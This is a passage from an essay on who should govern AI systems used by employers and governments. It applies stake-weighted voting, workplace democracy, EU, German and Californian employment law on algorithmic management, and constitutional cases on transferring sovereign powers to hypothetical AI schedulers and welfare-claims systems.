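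The all-subjected principle can also cover a large group of people. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states claim a right to prosecute foreigners living anywhere who forge their currency or plan terrorism against them. Such laws bind people all over the world. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one, so that being under orders is one serious way of being affected. This seems right for the firm, since it gives the depot's neighbours some claim and the drivers a larger one, though it leaves open how much larger.

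### Say in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effects on her interests. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. A person with no stake should have no power over the decision, while a person who is the only one with a stake, such as in what she herself thinks, should have all of it.

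Suppose the firm wants its AI system to call drivers in at two hours' notice so that parcels arrive sooner. The change would cost each of the 1,000 workers 5 units of wellbeing, through lost sleep and missed bedtimes, and would give each of 50,000 customers 0.05 units. With one vote each, the customers win by 50,000 to 1,000. If votes are weighted by stakes, the totals are

workers: 1,000 × 5 = 5,000

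customers: 50,000 × 0.05 = 2,500

and the workers win.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result about such votes. When the choice is between options x and y, person i's vote has the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|,

where Iᵢ measures how well that person's interests fare under an option, and f is a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the winning option is always the one with the larger total of f(Iᵢ). This is because the weights on one side add up to everything that side would gain, and the weights on the other side add up to everything it would lose. The example gives nobody extra importance, so the vote simply rejects a change that would do 2,500 units more harm than good. The method also prevents a well-known paradox of majority voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third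 prefers C to A.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that there is still reason to vote when the stakes are known, because people often know roughly how much is at stake for others without knowing which side they would take. Suppose the firm correctly thinks that short notice matters a lot to every driver, but 300 of them would welcome it because they want the overtime. If it matters as much to them as to the others, the change now passes, with 4,000 votes (1,500 from those drivers and 2,500 from the customers) against 3,500 from the other 700 drivers.

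The original example assumes that a driver's sleep and a customer's parcel can be measured on a single scale, treats all customers alike, and leaves out the shareholders and the depot's neighbours. If 10,000 of the customers were housebound and gained 0.5 units each, the customers' total would rise to 7,000, more than the workers' 5,000. Whoever measures the stakes therefore has much of the power over the decision, and at the firm that would probably be the management.

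Asking people how much they have at stake wouldn't help much because, as Goodin observes, they would exaggerate to get more votes. One alternative is to give everybody the same number of points to spread over many decisions. If each driver spent 60 of her 100 points on the notice period and each customer spent 1, the drivers would win by 60,000 to 50,000, but they would lose if each customer spent 2. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have defended a version of this scheme. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that a person's say in one decision should not shrink because other decisions also affect her. A driver who depends on the firm for her rota, her safety and her pension would have to divide her points among all three, leaving fewer for each.

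A deeper dispute concerns what a stake is. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure stakes by a theory of social justice, which would determine how much priority the worst-off should get, rather than by strength of feeling alone. Angell and Huseby reply that people disagree about justice, and that weighting votes by one theory settles their disagreement before anyone has voted. This objection is strong, but they also complain that the scheme could give a badly off person whom a decision barely affects more weight than a well-off person whose life depends on it. That seems to misread the formula, in which a small effect normally produces a small weight. Their own proposal, which is based on people's control over their lives, also requires measuring stakes. An investor with £10 million in the firm might claim a bigger stake than any driver. Angell and Huseby plausibly deny that more money means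 a stronger interest, but someone would still have to rule on the claim.

Cruder methods sometimes come close enough. Most customers would not vote on a rota, and if fewer than 1,000 did, the drivers would win even with equal votes. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca considers having voters weigh other people's stakes as they deliberate. With equal votes and full turnout, the drivers would then need 24,501 customers to decide that faster delivery did not justify the drivers' lost sleep.

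Goodin defends equal votes for general legislatures because they deal with many subjects. A person with little at stake in one law may have a lot at stake in another, so the differences roughly cancel out. They may not cancel out for a body with one job, such as a water board. A committee on the firm's rota would also have one job, so it would be hard to justify giving each customer the same vote as a driver.

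### A say over everything

The most common objection to the all-affected principle is that it gives everyone a say over everything. Nozick gave the example of several people who want to marry the same person, who loves somebody else. That person's choice of whom to marry may affect the suitors deeply, but nobody thinks they should vote on it.

Votes proportional to people's stakes do not quite solve this, since a rejected suitor may have a good deal at stake. Warren has a better reply, which limits the principle to essential interests in developing one's abilities and governing one's own life. A vote by the suitors would override those interests of the person they want to marry. But this reply depends mostly on a prior view about which choices belong to individuals, and the firm could claim that its choice of software belongs to the firm.

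*Defining the demos* (2012) proposes limiting what decision-makers may do to outsiders instead of giving the outsiders a vote. The depot's neighbours might well choose a ban on lorries before six over one vote each among 51,000 others, and the drivers might prefer a guaranteed eleven hours' rest. Fung and Gray report a similar argument by the political theorist Anna Stilz, who points out that a minority with a vote may still lose. But someone has to write the limits, and the neighbours could reasonably ask for a say in that.

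People can also have influence without voting. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest, having a union, and rules that require decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. The customers could have a complaints service, the neighbours a public hearing and the drivers a union, all without a world electorate.

Left to itself, though, informal influence tends to go to those with less at stake. Fung and Gray describe an argument by Thomas Christiano that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power in it, because having a lot at stake often means having poor alternatives. The driver who most needs a predictable rota, because she has a small child and no savings, is least able to risk threatening to quit, while the firm can manage without her for a week.

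The objection therefore works against giving everyone an equal vote on everything, but not against using the principle as a "tripwire", as Fung and Gray call it. When an AI system seriously affects people who have no influence over it, whoever installed it owes an explanation. There may be a good explanation, as there would be for the bakery that ruins a competitor by cutting prices.

### Employees and outsiders

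William Chan (2026), in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, asks who should take part when companies develop and oversee AI. He considers four possible reasons for including people: a decision affects them, they share an identity with the other participants, they are subject to the organisation's authority, or including them would have good effects. Outsiders are often affected, but Chan argues that they generally don't share that identity and aren't subject to the organisation's authority. He also argues that the good effects of including them don't require equal power, so companies should hear them but need not give them an equal say. Employees have a stronger claim, since they share interests and a culture with their colleagues and must obey their managers or risk their jobs.

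The argument from shared identity is the weaker part. A night driver and the head-office manager who bought the scheduling software may have little in common besides their employer. A self-employed courier who has worked alongside the drivers for ten years probably shares more with them than the manager does. If employment were the test, the firm could also weaken its workers' claims by turning them into contractors. And people sometimes come to identify with one another because they make decisions together, a possibility Chan mentions, so a lack of shared identity is a poor reason to stop them from deciding together.

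Subjection is a better reason, but it doesn't always favour employees. At the welfare ministry, the system's decisions bind claimants, who are outsiders, far more heavily than the officials who work there. Chan's argument is about companies, and he would leave control of public bodies to citizens as a whole. But companies can also have power over outsiders. For example, a platform may end a trader's business by closing her account.

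Chan gives companies a choice between a modest say for outsiders, which he considers uncontroversial, and an equal say, which he considers unjustified. There are many options in between. For example, the firm could let the neighbours block departures before six but give them no say in anything else.

Chan is more persuasive about what goes wrong inside companies. Technology firms have dismissed members of their own responsible-AI teams while calling for AI to be democratised, and executives who ignore expert employees are unlikely to listen to outsiders. He therefore puts more hope in workplace democracy, which gives employees real power over how their firm is run. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, likewise uses the principle to support management by workers. But Chan accepts that the employees of a profitable AI company might unanimously back a product that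 harms other people, and he wants democratic governments to regulate such companies.

### What public consultations bind anyone to do

Governments and AI companies have already consulted the public about AI. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. No government had to follow their recommendations. Random selection also gives no extra weight to people with more at stake. If one adult in twenty claimed a benefit, an assembly of 60 would contain about three claimants.

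Companies have kept at least as much control. When OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, it said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. That year Meta held a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people from four countries, but it did not have to act on their views.

Anthropic went somewhat further, also in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the results. It later added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to the rules for its Claude models. The participants had some influence, but Anthropic chose which of their ideas to use.

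A promise to obey a vote can also mean little. From 2009 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to follow the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in 2012, about 88% of voters opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing such votes. Only about 670,000 people had voted, far short of the roughly 300 million required, so Facebook went ahead with the changes.

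The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, ranks such arrangements by how far power has moved from a single authority to a democratic process. The levels range from processes that merely inform the authority to ones that make binding decisions. The Belgian assembly and the companies' consultations belong near the bottom, and the framework does not oblige any company to move up. Boards of randomly selected citizens with the authority to govern large platforms' algorithms, as proposed by the political theorist Ugur Aytac, would rank much higher.

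A board like that could overrule the company, which the logistics firm's drivers would need if the scheduler left them too little time to sleep. Employees in some countries already have a limited power of this kind, because the law requires their employer to consult them, or even get their representatives' agreement, before installing such a system.

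## What employers may decide for their staff

A firm that hands its rota to an AI system needs the right to set that rota. Ownership explains less of this right than people tend to assume. A logistics firm that owns its lorries can keep a driver out of them, but owning a lorry doesn't oblige anyone else to drive it at five on Tuesday morning.

That duty comes from the contract. The economist Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), described employment as an agreement to obey an employer's directions, within certain limits, in return for pay. The contract sets those limits, and the employer decides the daily work within them, since neither side can know in advance what will need doing.

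Statutes determine much of what the employment contract leaves open. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. Germany's Trade Code lets an employer decide the content, place and time of work, but the employer must use reasonable discretion, which includes weighing the employee's interests. A Californian firm therefore has broader powers to hand over to an AI system than a German firm with an identically worded contract.

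### Private government

In *Private Government* (2017), based on her Tanner Lectures, Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when the people governed have no say in its decisions and can't demand an account of them. By that definition, most American workplaces are private governments. Anderson accepts that complicated work needs managers, but she objects to managers who don't answer to the people they manage. On her account, the logistics firm was already a private government when a man wrote the rota, so bringing him back would not resolve her objection.

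The usual reply is that market competition limits employers' power. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a manager has no more power over a typist than a shopper has over a grocer, since each can only take their business elsewhere. Tyler Cowen, responding to Anderson in the same book, added that firms compete for staff by offering decent conditions. Anderson answers that a dictator whose subjects may emigrate is still a dictator, even if their freedom to leave may give him a reason to treat them better.

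The reply is partly right. If a harsh scheduler makes 100 more drivers leave each year, and replacing each one costs £4,000, the firm loses £400,000 a year and has a good reason to soften the rota. A softer rota also helps drivers who can't afford to leave, but only while the firm can't tell them apart from the others. A system that predicts who is likely to resign could give those drivers the good shifts and leave the bad ones to drivers who can't afford to go.

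### What the law gives employees

An employer can tell its staff about an AI system, or use it only if they agree. It can also consult them, which means hearing their views before it decides, though it may still go ahead if they object. Another option is to have a human decide each case, such as a dismissal, but this gives staff no extra influence over the system, because the employer chooses the human.

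The European Union's AI Act mainly gives employees a right to be informed. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" system at work, according to the wording reproduced by SpringLex (2024). High-risk systems include software for dismissing people or evaluating their performance. This duty does not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 moved the start date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The law firm Freshfields finds it unclear whether the act creates a separate duty to inform or relies on existing national rules. The act leaves existing duties to consult workers in place, according to the European Commission's *Recital 92*.

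The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). If a state misses the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

The directive (on EUR-Lex) requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end someone's contract or account, including a self-employed courier's. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems, and platforms with more than 250 workers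 in the country must pay for the representatives' expert. If there are no representatives, the platform only has to inform the workers. The consultation requirement does not cover self-employed couriers.

Germany gives employees a share in the decision. Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), the employees of a workplace can elect a works council. On certain matters the employer can act only if the council agrees, and an arbitration board decides if they can't reach agreement. The Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* lists the start and end of working hours and the introduction of monitoring software among these matters, so an AI scheduler that scores drivers would fall under both. For other AI projects, the employer may only have to inform or consult the council, depending on what the system does, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

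The Federal Labour Court has read the rule on monitoring broadly. The law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains that equipment counts if it is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The court treats the council's right as defensive, so a council can use it to resist or reshape a system but not to demand one. Another law firm, Luther, complains that some councils obstruct software just to use their rights. That may happen, but the arbitration board limits how long a council can hold out.

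German courts generally treat a measure that burdens employees as ineffective if the employer skipped the works council's agreement, so a driver may have no duty to follow a new rota that the council never approved. In Austria, monitoring systems that affect human dignity are similarly unlawful without the council's consent, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). But councils exist only where employees elect them, and fewer than half of German private-sector employees have one.

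California has focused on keeping humans involved in decisions about workers. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, quotes Newsom as objecting to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements", which would have covered even basic scheduling software. The successor bill, SB 947, dropped the advance notice requirement (Fisher Phillips, 2026), and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for.

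From 1 July 2027, under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a Californian employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the result from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employee gets written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely mainly on the system. The penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than the cost of a careful review. Before passing the bill, legislators removed provisions that covered the "deactivation" of workers and let workers sue for damages.

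Before these laws, California had few rules for employers who managed people by algorithm. Its anti-discrimination rules for automated systems had applied since October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*). Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center was therefore exaggerating slightly when she told Merchant (2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*) that these employers had faced "literally no rules of the road".

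### What a board must keep

Company law also limits how far companies can hand decisions to AI. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, puts a company under the direction of a board whose members must be natural persons, so an AI system can't be a director.

Boards can still delegate a great deal, as long as they supervise the work. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses. He had reported remarkable profits from supposedly low-risk trading, and his superiors had not found out how he made them. An English court later disqualified three of the bank's former directors, holding that directors may delegate tasks but must keep enough knowledge of the business to oversee the people who do them.

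By that standard, the logistics firm's board may let an AI system write rotas, forecast demand and recommend which depots to close. The directors have to decide what the system is for and what it may not do, make sure that someone checks its work, and remain able to stop using it. If they resolved in advance to close every depot it recommended closing, they would have stopped exercising judgment. It is less clear what they should do if the system's recommendations have been better than theirs for five years. Directors may rely on experts, and a good record is evidence of expertise. But Leeson had a good record too, so they would need a way to check the system that did not rely on its own reports.

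The British duty has an exception for agreements the company has properly entered into, even if they restrict what its directors can decide later. A board that thought the matter through could therefore sign a ten-year contract for the scheduler. Directors owe the duty to the company, so a driver who thinks they approved the system without reading the papers can't sue them for it.

### The same scheduler at two depots

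Two hypothetical versions of the firm, each with 1,000 workers, are about to install the scheduler. One is a German company with a works council. The other is in California after July 2027 and has no works council or union.

1. **The plan.** In Germany, a limited company with between 500 and 2,000 employees must give them a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which oversees the management. The firm must also consult the works council about planned uses of AI early enough to take its views into account. The drivers can influence the plan but can't yet stop it. In California the board can approve the purchase without telling them.

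2. **The terms.** The German firm now needs the council's agreement. The council can bring in an expert at the firm's expense, and it can hold out until the firm agrees, for example, to publish rotas two weeks ahead and keep sick leave out of the scores. If talks fail, the arbitration board can impose a compromise, so the drivers can block the system for a while but perhaps not for good. The Californian firm sets the terms itself.

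3. **The launch.** If the German firm switches the system on early, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. The Californian drivers have no such power, but they may at least learn of the system in advance. SB 947 leaves the state's privacy rules in place, and from January 2027 those rules require larger businesses to give notice before they use software in place of human judgment to allocate work.

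4. **The weekly rota.** A German driver whose shifts break the agreement can go to the council, which can enforce it. SB 947 forbids a Californian firm to use the system to break labour or civil rights laws, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it, and this can apply to shifts. But its rules on human review and notice cover only discipline and dismissal. A driver who gets a week of four o'clock starts for an ordinary business reason can do little under it except complain or leave.

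5. **A dismissal.** A German notice of dismissal needs a handwritten signature. Before sending it, the firm must give the council its reasons and hear its response, or the dismissal is void. The council can't veto the dismissal, but if it objects on certain grounds and the driver sues, she can usually keep working until the case ends. In California a manager must corroborate the system's result, and the driver learns of its role when she learns that she has lost her job. She can ask what data it used. But the firm didn't need a good reason to dismiss her in the first place, so showing that the system misjudged her may not get her job back.

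6. **An update.** Six months later the supplier adds a feature that predicts which drivers will resign. The German firm has to go back to the council. The Californian firm may have to send out another notice.

The German drivers have the most power before the launch, when they act together, and less when one of them faces dismissal. The Californian drivers have almost no power before the launch, and their protection at dismissal depends on how seriously one manager takes the review. A German firm whose employees had never elected a council would be more like the Californian one, although Germany's law on unfair dismissal and European limits on fully automated decisions would still apply to its drivers.

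### Drivers who join later

Suppose the German council approves the scheduler in 2027 and a new driver joins in 2029. The agreement binds her from her first day, because works agreements apply to everyone at the workplace, including people who voted for a different council or arrived later. The firm can say that she took the job with the agreement already in place, which is some evidence of consent if she knew about it. The Platform Work Directive is fairly strict about notice, but even it lets a platform wait until a worker's first day to explain the systems that will manage her, and by then she may have left her old job.

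Her vote in council elections makes it more legitimate to hold her to the agreement. Employees elect a new council every four years, and either the council or the firm can normally cancel a works agreement with three months' notice. But on matters that need joint agreement, the old terms stay in force after cancellation until new ones replace them. If most drivers in 2031 wanted to drop the scheduler, their council would have to persuade the firm or the arbitration board. The same rule also protects the drivers, because the firm can't stop giving two weeks' notice of shifts just by cancelling the agreement.

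Existing staff don't always look after recruits. In 2007 the United Auto Workers accepted much lower pay for many new hires at Detroit's carmakers than for existing workers. SB 947 allows a similar trade, because a union contract can waive the whole law if it provides "protection from algorithmic management", and the law doesn't define how much. A union could trade the human review for a pay rise this year, and some drivers who later lost their jobs without a review would never have received the rise.

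The 2027 agreement can therefore require the new driver to work the present rota, much as a law passed before she could vote can bind her, as long as she and her colleagues can reopen the agreement. But winning the argument in 2031 will gain them little if nobody at the firm still knows how to plan shifts without the scheduler. The 2027 council could guard against this by making the firm keep a few planners who write one depot's rota by hand every month.

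## Constitutional limits on handing over sovereign powers

A welfare ministry that cites a statute as its authority to automate claims relies on parliament's right to pass that statute. But parliament itself holds its powers on behalf of the voters who granted them, and the rule against passing on a delegated power protects whoever granted it.

Courts have ruled on which powers an elected government may give away on behalf of a people, though seldom in cases about software. Since the 1950s European states have handed law-making powers to the bodies that became the European Union, and citizens have repeatedly sued to stop the transfers. Israel's Supreme Court has ruled on a transfer to a private company. In these cases the judges asked whether the government had the right to transfer the power at all, so the people who sued did not have to prove that the new decision-maker would do a bad job.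 The claims system's low error rate does not settle whether a government has that right.

### The Lisbon judgment

The Treaty of Lisbon, which EU governments signed in December 2007, widened the EU's powers and let member states outvote one another on more subjects. Germany's parliament approved it in 2008. Fifty-three members of its elected chamber (the Bundestag) and several other complainants then asked the country's highest court to stop it.

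The German Federal Constitutional Court let the Treaty of Lisbon stand in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, but found that a German law on parliament's role in EU affairs gave parliament too little say. The court barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament had corrected the law. All the judges agreed on the result, and all but one on the reasoning, according to the court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). Parliament passed new laws that September, and Germany ratified the treaty.

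The court first had to explain how an ordinary citizen could complain about a treaty at all. It relied on the right to vote:

1. Every adult citizen has a right to take part in electing the Bundestag.
2. An election also gives direction to what the state does, because voters choose between rival programmes.
3. Elections would lose their meaning if the elected body had too few tasks and powers left to act on the result.
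4. So a law that moves too much power away from the Bundestag can violate each voter's own right, even if she can still cast her ballot.

On this view, a claimant who votes every four years for a parliament that can no longer change the benefit rules has lost part of her right to vote. The court based this right on human dignity. It held that the state may not subject citizens to a political authority they cannot escape and cannot influence as equals.

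The court's strictest rule is that Germany may not give the EU *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide on one's own powers. A body with that power could take on others without ever needing Germany's permission again, so agreeing to the first transfer would mean agreeing to all later ones. The court also forbade "blanket authorisations", but it expected any institution with a mandate to develop its own aims and interpret its powers generously. It accepted this as long as someone outside the institution could check the results.

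Two parts of the treaty came close to breaking these rules. "Bridging clauses" let the governments, if they all agreed, move a subject from unanimous to majority voting without a new treaty, which would end Germany's veto on that subject. Under the general bridging clause, any national parliament could block the change within six months. The court thought this safeguard too weak, partly because ministers might not realise how many future vetoes they were giving up. It held that Germany's representative may agree only after parliament has passed a law or, for some narrower clauses, voted to approve the change. Parliament's silence may not count as approval. The court also required a law before Germany could agree to any use of the "flexibility clause", which let the EU pursue its goals where the treaties gave it no specific power.

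Parliament's duty continues after it has voted, because the court made it permanently responsible for how the EU develops. If the EU's power outgrows its democratic basis, Germany must press for change and, in an extreme case, refuse to take any further part.

The court also named areas in which a democracy must keep room to decide for itself: criminal law, the use of force by police and army, the budget, social policy, and cultural matters such as schools and family law. On social policy, German legislators must take all the fundamental decisions themselves. Germany may join shared military command centres and pool its forces with other countries, but the Bundestag must approve each deployment. The court asked whether Germany kept substantial room to decide. It declined to fix how many powers Germany must keep, and it considered the number of German laws that originate in Brussels irrelevant.

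Transfers must also be revocable in principle. The Treaty of Lisbon was the first EU treaty to give states an explicit right to leave. A state can use it without giving reasons, even if the other members object. If the state and the EU reach no agreement, its membership ends two years after it gives notice. The court concluded that integration could be reversed.

Germany's constitution has a core, including democracy and human dignity, that no amendment may change. The judges described this protection as a response to democracies that had eroded slowly or collapsed suddenly. They concluded that no parliament, however large its majority, may merge Germany into a European federal state, because only the people can give up their right to rule themselves.

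### What the critics said

Most scholars reacted very critically to the judgment, according to *On the Lissabon Urteil* (2009). Grimm (2009), a former judge of the same court, accepts most of it in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, but argues that the court moved too quickly from the rule that democracy is untouchable to the rule that German statehood is too. If a European state were as democratic as Germany, Germans could join it and keep the principles that the constitution protects.

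The list of reserved areas drew more criticism. Halberstam and Möllers (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court Says 'Ja Zu Deutschland!'*, argue that the court made itself the sole arbiter of Germany's constitutional future, above even the people. They point out that voters in an open democracy keep changing their minds about what the state should do, so no theory can fix its necessary tasks in advance. The US Supreme Court tried to define the traditional areas of state regulation and gave up. This criticism is convincing, and even Grimm can defend the list only as a warning sign, since the court did not say what happens if the EU becomes heavily involved in one of the areas.

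Other critics found the judgment patronising. They argued that parliament could already have voted on the bridging clauses, so its decision to leave them to the government was a political choice like any other. Grimm replies that a German parliament may not give up certain responsibilities, a lesson from 1933, when the Reichstag let Hitler's government make laws without it. This reply is strong if the right belongs to each voter, because then parliament can't waive it for her.

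Halberstam and Möllers also point out an apparent mistake by the court. On some subjects, the treaty gives each state an "emergency brake" to suspend a proposal that the others want to pass. The court held that Germany's representative may use it only if parliament says so. If parliament is deadlocked, Germany cannot use it and the proposal goes ahead. Requiring parliament's approval protects voters when the government wants to give power away, but it can leave them less protected when the government wants to block a proposal.

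### Ireland, Denmark and Israel

Ireland's leading case is *Crotty v An Taoiseach* (1987). Raymond Crotty sued to stop the Irish government from ratifying the Single European Act, a treaty that twelve states had signed in 1986. A judge ordered the government to wait, which delayed the treaty for all twelve. The Supreme Court accepted most of the treaty because it stayed within the aims of the community that Irish voters had agreed to join in 1972. But it ruled, by three votes to two, that the government could not commit to the part on foreign policy without a referendum.

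That part mainly obliged governments to consult one another and consider each other's views. The two dissenting judges thought this duty gave up none of the government's power. The majority answered that the constitution gives the government the power to make foreign policy, and that the government may not agree to limits on this power that the constitution doesn't allow. The majority may have read too much into a duty to consult, but they judged the commitment before anyone could know how much it would limit the government. Voters approved the treaty in May 1987 by about 70% to 30%, and Ireland has since held referendums on most of the major EU treaties.

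Since 1953, Section 20 of Denmark's constitution has allowed parliament to transfer powers to international authorities "to such extent as shall be provided by statute". Five-sixths of the members, or 150 out of 179, must agree. If a bill gets only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. In May 1992 parliament voted 130 to 25 for the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU. This was 20 votes short of the five-sixths requirement, so the government had to hold a referendum, and 50.7% of voters rejected the treaty. They accepted it a year later, after Denmark had negotiated exceptions.

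A group of citizens argued that even this second approval was invalid because the treaty was too vague. The Danish Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1998, but held that a statute must specify the powers it transfers and can't let the international body define them. This is close to the German ban on *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. Section 20 covers only authorities that Denmark has set up with other states, so it would not apply if a Danish ministry delegated decisions to a software company.

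In Israel, a 2004 law allowed a private company to run one prison for 800 inmates. Its staff could use force, and its governor could put a prisoner in isolation for up to 48 hours. The state expected to save money and improve conditions, and it would keep inspectors on site. In November 2009, before the prison had opened, the Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one. Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, wrote that the transfer itself violated the prisoners' liberty and dignity, even if conditions improved, because a company working for profit would hold the state's power to lock people up. The dissenting judge, Edmond Levy, wanted to see how the prison worked before deciding.

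It is unclear how far Beinisch's reasoning extends to an AI system. If the problem was the company's profits, a government could avoid it by building its own system. If only public officials may use such force on people, it makes no difference who built the system. The ruling was also about imprisonment, which is a much more serious use of power than refusing a benefit claim.

### A test in five parts

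Taken together, these cases suggest a test for transfers of public power, although no court has put it in this form:

1. The transfer has a defined scope.
2. Whoever receives the power cannot extend it.
3. The people or their representatives can really take it back.
4. Substantial matters stay with people whom voters elect.
5. Parliament or the people approve each extension.

Suppose the welfare ministry drafts a bill under which the ministry "may use automated systems for any decision under this Act". The bill fails the first part because it is a blanket authorisation. A narrower bill might let an AI system decide new claims for sickness benefit under current rules, but not stop existing payments or accuse anyone of fraud.

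The second part is harder to check, because a system can change what it does without anyone rewriting its instructions. For example, in its first year a system might ask an official to phone a claimant who doesn't answer a letter, but by the third year it might have learned from past cases to suspend her claim instead. The German court tolerates generous interpretation, so it would let the system refine what counts as a good excuse. But suspending claims is a new kind of decision, which nobody authorized the system to make. Every January, auditors could list the kinds of decision the system makes and compare the list with the statute.

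The ministry can cancel the contract, but taking the power back could still be hard. Britain kept its own parliament, courts and civil service while it was in the EU, and leaving still took from March 2017, when it gave notice, until January 2020. If an official can decide 1,000 claims a year, the ministry needs 50 officials to decide its 50,000 annual claims. With only 5, it would take ten years to decide one year's claims. The bill therefore needs to set the number of trained officials the ministry must keep. The minister should also be able to switch the system off without waiting for a vote, so that the ministry doesn't repeat the German court's mistake of requiring one for the emergency brake.

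The fourth part looks safe as long as parliament sets the rates and conditions of sickness benefit and the system only applies them. But some settings that look technical are political. A system that refuses every claim it rates as at least 70% likely to be false will turn away more honest people than one with a 95% threshold. Parliament should decide how many sick people may lose their money for each cheat the state catches, because elected representatives should make that kind of choice. The fourth part also depends on how much power parliament keeps overall. Thirty agencies could each get their own statute, and every statute might seem modest, while parliament lost control of the whole.

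Parliament can't vote on every software update, but it can vote whenever the system is extended to a new kind of decision or a new group of people. A vote may still be hasty. New Zealand's parliament debated its welfare automation bill under urgency, which leaves less time for scrutiny. A simple majority also offers little protection to welfare claimants, who are a minority of voters. Denmark's rule for handing over sovereign powers would help them somewhat more, because just over a sixth of the members could force the government to either hold a referendum or drop the bill.

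The narrower bill could pass all five parts of the test if the ministry kept enough staff and parliament set the threshold. The claimant might still deny that she has any duty to accept the system's rulings, but she could no longer complain that parliament had handed over a power it had no right to hand over.

### Where the comparison with treaties breaks down

The German court accepted a lower democratic standard for the EU than for Germany partly because elected governments take part in EU decisions and citizens elect the European Parliament. An AI system has no electorate, so all its democratic backing has to come from the ministry and parliament. That is a reason to apply the test more strictly to AI than the courts applied it to the EU. A reason to apply it less strictly, at least in the early years, is that the ministry can overrule its claims system at any time, provided someone there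 can still judge a claim, whereas other member states can outvote Germany in the EU.

A bigger difference is that there may be no legal record of any transfer of power to an AI system. A treaty comes with an act of approval, which has a date and a text that citizens can challenge. The Lisbon complainants could go to court before the treaty took effect. An AI system remains a tool in law, and its decisions count as the ministry's own, so installing it does not change the ministry's legal powers. A claimant can appeal against her own refusal, but a voter who thinks that parliament has lost control of welfare has nothing to challenge unless the ministry needed a new statute to use the system.

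Grimm describes something similar in the EU. The European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice moved much power to Brussels through their interpretation of the treaties, without any change to the text. Grimm calls this a "creeping evisceration" of what national legislatures can do. Courts can at least read those interpretations, but if officials approve 4,998 of the system's 5,000 recommendations, the ministry's files will record all 5,000 as decisions by officials. The test is therefore of little use unless it also covers systems that only advise, and someone counts how often officials disagree with them.

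### Albania, Germany and California

Albania has announced a transfer of power to an AI system, but its law makes no such transfer. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, as the minister who would free public procurement from corruption. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can become a minister, which rules out software. The president instead signed a decree that made Rama responsible for setting up and overseeing a virtual ministry, as Albanian Times reported in *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. The opposition called the decree unconstitutional.

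Diella addressed parliament by video on 18 September 2025. In October Rama announced 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. In December a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. These events don't show that Diella has decided any tenders. Rama is legally responsible for whatever it does, so the title of minister gives it no extra powers. But if he can widen its role on his own, the arrangement fails the fifth part of the test.

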